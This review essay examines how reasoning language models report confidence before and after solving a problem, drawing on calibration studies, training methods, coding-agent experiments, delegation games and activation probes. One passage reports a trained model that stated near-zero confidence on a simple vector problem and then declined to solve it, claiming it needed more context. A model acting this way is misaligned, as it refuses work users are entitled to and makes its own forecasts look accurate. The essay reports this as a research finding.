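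In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether more reasoning helps. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA. All four models tended to be overconfident, often giving confidence above 85% for wrong answers. Only Claude and o3-mini allowed enough control over the amount of reasoning to compare low, medium and high settings.

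The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which says that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Averaged over the five datasets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more.

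The evidence for growing overconfidence is strongest on questions that a model got wrong at all three settings. On these, ECE rose by 7 percentage points from low to high for o3-mini, and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so o3-mini became about 7 points more confident in its wrong answers. That is a danger for a user who asks one of those questions, but no one can identify them beforehand, and the analysis leaves out the questions that a model always got right. If confidence rose by as much or more on those, the model would be no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether it got worse at this.

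### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how hard the questions are. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which both Yoon's and Zeng's studies tested, answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of the SimpleQA ones. Yoon and colleagues found that this model rarely states confidence below 55%, so it can be well calibrated on TriviaQA but not on SimpleQA. Mei and colleagues also found that a model's ECE was higher on datasets where its accuracy was lower, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini.

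The answer format also matters. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of one of ten described levels, R1-Distill-Qwen lost nearly all its advantage in ECE, scoring 0.184 against its counterpart's 0.195 on TriviaQA and 0.380 against 0.374 on NonambigQA. It kept its advantage in AUROC, with 0.806 against 0.735 on TriviaQA and 0.770 against 0.672 on NonambigQA. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage and found that, for the 32B models on SimpleQA, imitation training left AUROC almost unchanged (0.615 before and 0.611 after) while ECE got worse. So on factual questions, reasoning seems to improve the ranking of answers or leave it alone, and its effect on ECE depends on the format in which the evaluator asks for confidence.

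The studies also varied different things, since having a trace at all is different from having a longer one. Yoon and colleagues tried to extend traces by adding "Wait," at the end so that the model would continue, but this did not reliably improve calibration. Zeng and colleagues looked at the length that models chose for themselves. On science questions, longer traces went with lower accuracy and lower confidence, while ECE stayed roughly flat up to 10,000 tokens and then rose a little for the smaller models. These results can't show how length affects confidence, because models write more when a question is hard. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found something similar on tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks got harder, confidence fell after long reasoning but stayed high after short reasoning, even though the models were finding a smaller share of the solutions.

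*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) offers only weak evidence for its claim that longer reasoning does harm. It proposes that a model settles on an early guess and then accumulates text that agrees with it. Hiremath and Hiremath tested this on 47 trick questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, the opposite of what they predicted. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning budget. This is inconsistent with an ECE of 0.015, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

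### Newer models

There is less evidence on newer models, and most of it concerns the amount of reasoning or measures other than stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high, so some extra reasoning may have helped, but going from standard to high did not. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the models tested, 0.103.

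*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had models estimate quantities and give intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. No model's intervals contained it more than 44% of the time at any level of reasoning effort. Effort had no significant overall effect on the estimates, and models without reasoning were about as overconfident.

Two papers measured how often a model's repeated answers agree, which can stand in for stated confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models of two sizes with thinking on and off. Agreement predicted correctness slightly better with thinking off. At 32 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.956 with thinking off and 0.939 with it on for familiar kinds of question, and 0.893 and 0.830 for unfamiliar ones. The differences were not clear on any single dataset. But in *The Cost of Reasoning*, reasoning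 lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16 comparisons, while it usually raised the ECE of the probability that the models gave to their own answer tokens. Anyone claiming that reasoning helps or harms "confidence" therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured and which score was used to evaluate it.

How well a recent model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends heavily on the task. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.851 in one set of tests and 0.670 in another. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) found 0.638 for GPT-5 mini and 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on mathematics, well below DeepSeek-R1's 0.942 on AIME, even though AIME's problems are harder. Neither paper compares the same model with and without reasoning, so Yoon and colleagues' result still lacks a direct replication on models of this generation.

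### Trusting an answer and predicting one

There is fairly good evidence that working through a question helps a model judge its final answer. The confidence it reports afterward is the right figure for someone deciding whether to trust that answer, as long as they remember that it will probably be too high on obscure facts.

A good score after solving doesn't show that the model knew its chances beforehand, because in the studies by Yoon, Zeng and Mei, the model rated an answer it had already produced. This holds even at the 0% cut in Yoon's test, where the model had no trace but still wrote its answer before its confidence. R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC of 0.689 at that point therefore measures how well it judged an answer given without reasoning, not how well it could forecast its success. In the formula above, a good score after solving may come entirely from the (*r* − *q*)² term, which is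 the information the attempt added.

Some prompts explicitly tell the model to attempt the problem. In one condition, Zeng and colleagues gave the model a problem and the solution it had produced, and asked only for a confidence score. Their instructions included "Reason through the solution step by step, if helpful." That is reasonable for checking an answer, although it did not always help. DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA, for example, rose from 0.324 to 0.551. An evaluator who wanted a forecast and removed the solution but kept the instruction would be inviting the model to solve the problem.

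Ability does include reasoning, but this only supports leaving the trace on, not letting the model use it to finish the task. The model could instead use the trace to compare the problem with similar ones, or to look for the step most likely to go wrong. Whether that would work is unclear. In Yoon's experiment, explicitly assessing confidence added little, but the model always did this after working on the question, when there was perhaps little left to add.

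The translator tested herself on only one paragraph, so she still had to predict how the rest of the letter would go, whereas a reasoning model that finishes a short problem before replying has nothing left to predict. Finlay and colleagues therefore use different targets to train the confidence a model reports before solving and the confidence it reports afterward.

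## The view that confidence before and after solving are two different quantities

A model can state 50% confidence before attempting a problem and 95% after solving it without contradicting itself. The 50% may be a good estimate of how often it solves that problem, and the 95% a good estimate of whether the answer it has just written is right. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) phrases the first question as "Given my current capabilities, how likely am I to answer correctly?" and the second as "Is the specific answer correct?" On this view, it is a mistake to ask for one estimate and grade it as the other.

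Finlay and colleagues, at Cohere Labs, state the difference formally. Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the trace, *ŷ* the answer, and *c* = 1 if the answer is correct. Then

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

The probability *p*_question covers every response the model might write to the prompt, so an evaluator can estimate it by running the model many times and counting the successes. But *p*_answer concerns a single response. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once an answer exists, its objective chance of being correct is 0 or 1, and only a judge with limited information or computing power can be unsure. Confidence before solving therefore estimates a success rate, which may really be 50%, while confidence afterwards reflects the limits of the judge's ability to check the answer.

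Each kind of confidence has its own target. If the model answers the prompt *N* times, with outcomes *c*₁ to *c_N*, the target for confidence in advance is the success rate,

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j$$

and the target for confidence after the fact on run *i* is simply *cᵢ*. If 16 of 32 runs succeed, the advance target is 0.5 for all 32, while the target after solving is 1 for the 16 successes and 0 for the 16 failures.

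### A question solved in half of all runs

Suppose a model gets a question right in half of all runs. Before a run, its best estimate is 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the run succeeds or fails.

After solving a problem, the model may have a check that catches its errors. If it states 95% after every right answer and 5% after every wrong one, its Brier score is 0.0025. With a perfect check, it could state 100% and 0% instead and score 0.

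| What the model states | Squared error against the run | Squared error against the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% before every run | 0.25 | 0 |
| 95% after right answers, 5% after wrong ones | 0.0025 | 0.2025 |

An evaluator who scores both against single runs will conclude that the forecast is poor, though no better forecast exists.

The 0.25 is also useful for detecting contamination. Let *s* be the number a model states alongside a run, on a question with success rate *q*. Over many runs of that question,

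$$E[(s-c)^2] = E[(s-q)^2] + q(1-q) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s,c)$$

The covariance is positive if the model tends to state higher numbers on the runs that succeed. If the number has no connection with how the run turns out, the covariance is zero and the expected score can't be below *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 here. A supposedly advance number that beats this floor must therefore contain information about the run it accompanies. (A single run proves nothing, since a model that states 60% and happens to succeed scores 0.16.)

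That information most likely comes from an attempt made before the model stated the number, but a stated number can also influence what follows. Li and colleagues trained a model first on correct answers and then on confidence alone. The model learned to state a confidence of 0.003 on a simple vector problem without attempting it, and then made that forecast come true by declining to solve the problem, saying it needed more context.

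The floor works as a test only when the stated confidence and the answer come from the same run. Barkan and colleagues collected them in separate requests for their single-step tasks, which makes the covariance zero. On the 50% question, a model that solved the problem in the forecasting request and reported 95% or 5% would then score about 0.45 against an unrelated run, much worse than if it had stated 50%. On a question it always or never solves, doing the same would give it a nearly perfect score.

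An average score over many questions can't be compared with 0.25 either. If a model always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the rest, an honest forecaster could in principle score 0. The right floor is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the questions, which can only be estimated by running the model repeatedly on each question.

For coding agents this floor may be low. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. They found that outcomes clustered by task at 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that all runs of a task end the same way. If half of all runs succeeded and the clustering were 0.8, the average floor would be about 0.05. Using the wrong target does less harm on such tasks because their success rates are usually close to 0 or 1.

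### Training a model to state both

CALIBER, the training method that Finlay and colleagues propose, fixes the order of every response: confidence in advance, the trace, the answer, and confidence after the fact. Because the advance number comes first, the model can't have written an attempt before it. This is a firmer safeguard than an instruction like "Do not solve it at all", which *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses in its advance prompt, but it requires a developer to have trained the model to use the format. Someone using a commercial reasoning model can usually ask for fields only in the visible reply, which comes after the trace.

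Earlier methods trained models to give a single confidence number. Three of them placed it after the answer. Damani and colleagues (RLCR) trained it on whether that answer was correct. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (COREA), trained it on the success rate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (DCPO), trained it on a mixture of the two. Li and colleagues (CoCA) placed the number before the answer and trained it on the success rate.

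CALIBER's training samples 32 responses to each prompt. A correctly formatted response *i* earns

$$R_i = c_i + 1 + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{pre},i}-\hat{p}(x))^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{post},i}-c_i)^2\bigr]$$

where the 1 on its own is the reward for the format. At first, the advance numbers collapsed to a handful of values. The training method learns from differences in reward among responses to the same prompt, and all 32 share one advance target, so similar advance numbers earn similar rewards and the model learns little from them. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the advance number alone at first, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 of the 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

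The researchers trained on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and tested mainly on BigMathDigits, a set of 1,000 more problems of the same kind. For comparison, they trained versions of the four earlier methods under the same conditions, simplifying three of them (marked "lite" in the table).

| BigMathDigits | ECE, 7B | Brier, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | Brier, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
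|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | 0.079 | 0.142 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.787 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.115 | 0.811 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| CALIBER, after solving | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

The paper's main result is that CALIBER's ECE for the 7B model was 0.028, 52.5% lower than DCPO-lite's 0.059. The other scores improved much less. CALIBER improved on the best earlier Brier score (0.136) by 0.006 and on the best earlier AUROC (0.793) by 0.013. For the 30B model, its ECE was only 0.001 better than the best earlier method's, and two earlier methods had a higher AUROC. CALIBER was slightly less accurate than models trained only to answer correctly, scoring 78.0% against 78.9% at 7B and 81.7% against 83.3% at 30B. The researchers also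 used the 1,000 test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, which probably inflates every method's score on this test.

CALIBER did better on questions unlike its training data, where its ECE was lower than the best earlier method's in five of six comparisons. On GPQA its ECE was 0.093 against 0.127 for the 7B model and 0.025 against 0.090 for the 30B model. On TriviaQA it was 0.082 against 0.121 for the 7B model and 0.111 against 0.119 for the 30B model. On SimpleQA it was 0.296 against 0.464 for the 7B model, but for the 30B model DCPO-lite had a lower ECE than CALIBER, 0.374 against 0.399. CALIBER's AUROC was not clearly higher than the best earlier method's in any of the six comparisons.

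CoCA-lite is the only method in the table that has the model state its confidence before solving the problem, and the comparison is unfair to it in two ways. Its confidence is scored against single runs, a mismatch that Finlay and colleagues themselves warn about. It also drops the original CoCA's separate rewards for confidence tokens and answer tokens. When Li and colleagues removed that separation, AUROC on coding questions fell from 0.74 to 0.52. At 30B, CoCA-lite's Brier score of 0.143 is about what a model would get by stating its average accuracy, 82.8%, every time.

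### How much the matching matters

Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the targets swapped, using single runs for the confidence given before solving and the success rate for the confidence given after. For the 7B model on BigMathDigits, the swapped version had a slightly better ECE (0.024 against 0.028) and Brier score (0.126 against 0.130), but a lower AUROC. At 30B, the original version was clearly better, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.087. It also had a lower ECE in all six comparisons on the other datasets.

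These results favour matching the targets, though some of the matched model's advantage at 30B may come from its training schedule. That model trained for 100 steps on the advance number, then 400 on everything. The one schedule the paper describes for the swapped version is 400 steps on the later number and the answer, then 100 on everything.

Ma and colleagues train the later number on a mix of the single-run result and the success rate, because the success rate is a less noisy target. On the 50% question, the single-run result is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the success rate over 32 runs has a standard deviation of 0.09. The drawback is that with an equal mix, a wrong answer to this question gets a target of 0.25 instead of 0, so the model learns to report too much confidence in it. The table gives some support for using the success rate at 7B, where COREA-lite,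 which trains the later number on it, had a higher AUROC than RLCR, even though RLCR's target matches what the later number is meant to measure. At 30B, RLCR had the higher AUROC.

Which target trains a model best is still an open question, but that doesn't affect the argument about scoring. A forecast of how often a model succeeds should be compared with how often it succeeds, even if a noisier or steadier target turns out to be better for training.

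The evidence is weaker for confidence stated before solving, because Finlay and colleagues score only the number stated after solving. For the earlier number, they report the average on questions the model went on to get right and the average on those it got wrong.

| Average stated confidence | Before, right | Before, wrong | After, right | After, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BigMathDigits | 78.5% | 62.6% | 83.5% | 54.5% |
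| 30B, BigMathDigits | 93.6% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 64.6% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 42.9% | 37.2% | 46.8% | 33.9% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 87.8% | 87.6% | 53.4% | 44.3% |

On BigMathDigits, the 7B model's advance confidence averaged about 75%, close to its accuracy of 78%, and was clearly higher on the questions it got right. The 30B model's advance confidence averaged about 93%, against an accuracy of 82%, and barely differed between right and wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the 30B model's advance confidence was about 88%, and its accuracy was 5%. The shorter training on the advance number alone may partly explain this. Still, giving a model a separate field for its forecast and the right target to learn from did not ensure a good forecast.

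One of the paper's examples shows how a trace can add information that changes a model's confidence. The 7B model stated 80% confidence before solving a word problem about flu, in which one person's infection spreads to 196 people over two rounds and the task is to find how many people each person infects per round. In its trace, the model set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, although the problem required a whole number. It then guessed 14, when the right answer is 13, and lowered its confidence to 30%. The 80% may still have been a fair forecast if the model usually sets up such equations correctly, but one run can't show whether it does.

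### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Longer tasks make it easier to separate the stages, because an evaluator can control what the agent may do. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that need changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

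Separate agents built on the same models then estimated the chance of success. One gave its estimate before the run. It saw the task description and could read the code repository, but couldn't edit files or execute code. Another saw the partial run at 25%, 50% and 75% completion. A third reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), already applied to the repository. It did not receive the reasoning behind the patch, so in the notation above it had *x* and *ŷ* but not *z*. In a final version of the review, the agent had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

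The table gives AUROC, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them, and overconfidence in percentage points.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC, after a search for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
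| Overconfidence, before | +35 | +77 | +37 |
| Overconfidence, after | +39 | +55 | +34 |
| Overconfidence, after a search for bugs | +26 | +40 | +20 |

All three models were badly overconfident at both stages. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish one task from another. For each model, the advance estimate had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. The intervals overlap heavily, so this could be chance, but there is no sign that seeing the patch helped. A perfect judge would do at least as well with the patch as without it. These models seem to have judged patches by how plausible they looked. In one task, on a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the advance agent gave 45%, while the reviewer gave 82% after reading a sensible-looking patch that failed.

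By contrast, Kale (2026, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*) found that on short questions, confidence after answering was generally better than confidence before answering on both calibration and discrimination. Confidence before and after solving can thus be two different quantities without the later one always being easier to estimate.

Estimates mostly fell during the runs. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. (Barkan and colleagues found that the Sonnet models' confidence rose as they worked.) The decline did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, since estimates fell about as much on both. Claude's fell slightly more on successes, by 46 points against 38 on failures. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

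Perhaps there was little evidence of the outcome at that stage. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a small model to predict the outcome of a coding run from its first 20,000 tokens. By that point, 88% of runs in their largest dataset had already run tests and 33% had edited code. Yet the predictions separated successful from failed runs of the same task no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51). This predictor was not the agent's own confidence, but the result suggests that early work may add very little to a forecast made from the task alone. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that evaluators can miss this when they score a predictor on many tasks together, because it may score well just by identifying the hard tasks.

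Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, at about twice the cost ($0.52 per task against $0.23). Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the agents had become better at telling successful patches from failed ones or had only lowered their estimates overall. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so they had only dropped overall. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit the observed success rate gave a much better ECE, 0.01 against 0.30, without any search for bugs. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. These differences would mean that both models had become better at telling the patches apart, but neither was statistically significant in a sample this small.

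The study compared each advance estimate with the result of a single run rather than a success rate over repeated runs, so the advance scores partly reflect luck. If outcomes on SWE-bench Pro cluster by task as strongly as in the runs that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed, luck would explain only a little of the weakness in the AUROCs. Luck can't explain average overconfidence of 35 points or more.

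Kaddour and colleagues blocked code execution so that the advance agent would not anchor on a partial solution of its own. This separates the stages before and after solving better than a short question can, because a model can both solve an arithmetic problem and check the result in its trace. The average SWE-bench Pro task needs changes to 107 lines across about four files, and the advance agent can't run the tests that determine whether those changes work. However much it thinks about the fix, it still has to predict the test results.

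The advance agent could still draft the fix in thought, because it could read the code and nothing in the set-up stopped it from planning changes. In the dark-mode task, it was mainly unsure of the exact name of a Chromium setting, which suggests that it had already worked out roughly what it would write. It couldn't learn from that draft how the scored run turned out, since another agent made that run. But it may have learned a good deal about how hard the task was, and an evaluator who wanted a judgment made without any attempt would have to count the draft as contamination.

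## The view that confidence should be read from choices or activations, not asked for

Asking a model for a percentage may be a poor way to find out how confident it is. Language models learn from human writing, which includes people describing how sure they are, so a model can produce a plausible percentage without drawing on any information about its own abilities. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore argues that evaluators should ignore models' self-reports and test whether the models can use their uncertainty to do better at a task. Psychologists do this with animals, which can't state a confidence level but can decline a hard trial.

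A model's account of itself can be very unreliable. Ackerman's prompt to Claude Opus 4.1 included 50 earlier questions with the model's own answers, but didn't mark those answers right or wrong. When Opus explained its decisions, one reply put its score at 11 out of 50 and another put it at 32.

Other researchers bypass the model's output and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer will be right. In principle, a probe could detect uncertainty that doesn't show in the model's stated confidence or its choices.

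### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the confidence a model states with what it then does with its answer. The model first answered a question. In a second request, it saw the question and its answer again, along with its reasoning trace if it was a reasoning model, and chose one of ten confidence levels. In a third, it decided whether to submit the answer to a user or withhold it and say "I don't know".

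Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same confidence levels, one for separating submitted answers from withheld ones and one for separating right answers from wrong ones. The tests covered four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B with thinking on), each on four question sets. Confidence predicted the decision to submit or withhold better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 cases, with a median AUROC difference of 0.16.

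Even a perfectly calibrated model could show such a difference. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, states 60% on another 50 and gets 30 right, and withholds the answers it rated 60%. Its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1, but separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70.

Kumaran tried to rule out this problem using four models without reasoning. He took the probability each model gave its chosen option as a measure of the evidence for that answer, then removed the part of stated confidence that this probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence for it.

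But ordinary misjudgment could produce the same pattern. A model that wrongly rates an answer highly will state high confidence in it and submit it, so its errors will predict its decisions without predicting correctness. The test is also less informative for reasoning models because, after a long trace, they put nearly all their probability on one option, which makes that probability a poor measure of the evidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a related pattern in four models. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, but it still improved predictions of when a model would abstain.

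These results justify caution about stated confidence, but they don't show that choices are a better guide to correctness. If something other than evidence affects both the stated level and the decision to submit, looking only at the decision won't remove its influence. The decisions did carry some information about correctness, since the reasoning models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in all 16 cases, by 5 to 26 percentage points. But the models made those decisions after answering, so the decisions weren't forecasts.

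### Ackerman's Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, which Ackerman presented at ICLR 2026, the model decides whether to answer each question itself. It first takes a baseline test to establish which questions it gets right. The questions come from GPQA and SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

The model then sees the record of 50 other questions, which also shows whether a simulated teammate got each one right. For each new question, it can answer or output "T" to delegate it to the teammate. Its aim is for the team to get as many right as possible, so it should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the ones it can't. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better.

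A model might do well just by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore uses a partial correlation between choosing to answer and baseline correctness, which is the correlation left after removing what surface cues can predict about each. The cues include the subject, the length of the question, the share of characters that aren't letters and, for GPQA, human ratings of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, they also include the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. With a single cue *z*, the partial correlation between *x* and *y* is

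$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the choice to answer correlates at 0.30 with baseline correctness, and how easy a question looks correlates at 0.5 with the choice and 0.4 with correctness. Controlling for how easy the question looks, the partial correlation between choice and correctness is 0.10/√(0.75 × 0.84), or about 0.13, so how easy the question looks accounts for more than half of the apparent self-knowledge.

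Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was about 0.3. Many models scored reliably above zero on at least one set, but few did on all four. Newer models generally scored higher.

A correlation of 0.3 may be stronger than it looks, because a model's overall willingness to delegate limits how high its correlation can be. A model that gets half the questions wrong but delegates only a fifth of them can reach at most 0.5, even if it delegates only questions it would have got wrong. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the project, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little given the teammate's ability, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. A choice depends on both the model's confidence and how confident it must be to act, as in the contracting experiment by Barkan and colleagues.

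Ackerman found higher values, up to nearly 0.5 for the best model on multiple-choice questions, by replacing baseline correctness with baseline entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the answer options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option has the same. The models tended to delegate questions on which their baseline entropy had been high. Comparing delegation with entropy is a more sensitive test of whether a model acts on its uncertainty, because the model isn't penalized for delegating a question it had been unsure about but guessed right. It doesn't show that the uncertainty was accurate, though. The models' baseline token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

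The best support for reading confidence from choices instead of asking for it is a comparison in the appendix of Ackerman's paper. Ackerman asked the models that return token probabilities how confident they were of getting each question right. In most cases, their stated confidence was more closely related to surface cues, and less closely related to entropy, than their delegation choices were.

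Choices still depended heavily on surface cues, and nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 delegated well enough for the team to outscore its better member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

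Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told (truthfully or not) that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to give a different one without seeing what it said before. Ackerman compares how often the model changes its answer after this message with how often it does so after a neutral message that its response was lost. A model that changes 60% of its answers after hearing that it was wrong and 20% after the neutral message scores 0.5, because it gained 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The best models scored only about 0.5. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that Ackerman could not explain by another strategy, such as choosing an implausible option.

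### Solving the question before delegating it

Reading confidence from a choice doesn't prevent contamination, because a reasoning model can solve a question in its trace before deciding whether to delegate it. In the earlier example, a model solves 60 of 100 problems but can't predict which. If it works through each one, keeps the 62 that pass its check and delegates the other 38, its choices correlate with correctness at 0.71. That is more than twice the highest value in Ackerman's results, even though the model in this example has no foresight. Controlling for surface cues wouldn't help, because the result of the check isn't a surface cue.

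This probably had little effect on Ackerman's main results, because few of the runs involved thinking. The paper lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as running with thinking on, and each also ran with it off. The GPT-5 runs used the non-thinking version.

Ackerman found that entropy correlated less strongly with delegation when the models had thinking on. Ackerman points out that models in this mode give almost all their probability to one answer, which leaves little variation in entropy for delegation to correlate with. The lower correlations therefore don't show that thinking weakens self-knowledge, or that the models delegated without first solving the questions.

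Ackerman also tested a version in which the model outputs only its decision, then sees the question again if it chooses to answer. In the main game, the possible answers compete with "T" to be the next token, so a strong candidate answer might make "T" less likely even if the model hasn't assessed its confidence. Some models, selected from those that had done well in the main game, generally still showed the effect in the decision-only version, though it was smaller. With thinking off, this version comes closest to testing confidence in advance.

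A reader of *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, the project's first interim report, asked whether the model could decide whether to delegate before choosing an answer. Ackerman replied that the combined format was meant to make the model think about what it might answer, not just whether the question looked hard. The format was therefore not intended to prevent the model from attempting the question. Such tests are difficult to design because considering possible answers draws a model's attention away from surface cues but, for a reasoning model, may amount to solving the question.

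### A probe between the trace and the answer

What a probe measures depends on what it is trained to predict. Kumaran trained two probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B, with thinking off, just after it had answered a multiple-choice question. One predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer, with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen the request to decide. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of only 0.66.

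Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained probes to predict correctness in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. Their probe reads the activations at the last token before the final answer, after the trace has ended. If *h* is the list of activation values at that point, the probe calculates

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

where *w* and *b* are learned weights and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, with ten traces per question. Its ECE was between 5 and 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence.

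| Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The comparison on TriviaQA favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of marked answers to that dataset's questions. When Xi and colleagues also used TriviaQA results to rescale the stated confidence, the ECE of the stated confidence on that dataset fell to 0.013, about the same as the probe's. The probe's results are more impressive on the other three datasets, where its ECE averaged about 0.06, compared with 0.274 for the rescaled confidence. The probe also had a higher AUROC, for example 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions, and rescaling could not have produced that improvement.

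The probe was much less useful for choosing between several answers to the same question. On questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Most of its success came from identifying which questions the model tended to get right. But chance is 0.5, so the probe also detected something about the particular attempt.

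Neither the probe nor the model's stated confidence detected mistakes that the model made consistently. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice MMLU question under four different orderings of the options, the probe still gave that answer an average probability of 0.67. The probe was also less reliable outside factual questions. On MATH-500, it could still rank answers, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

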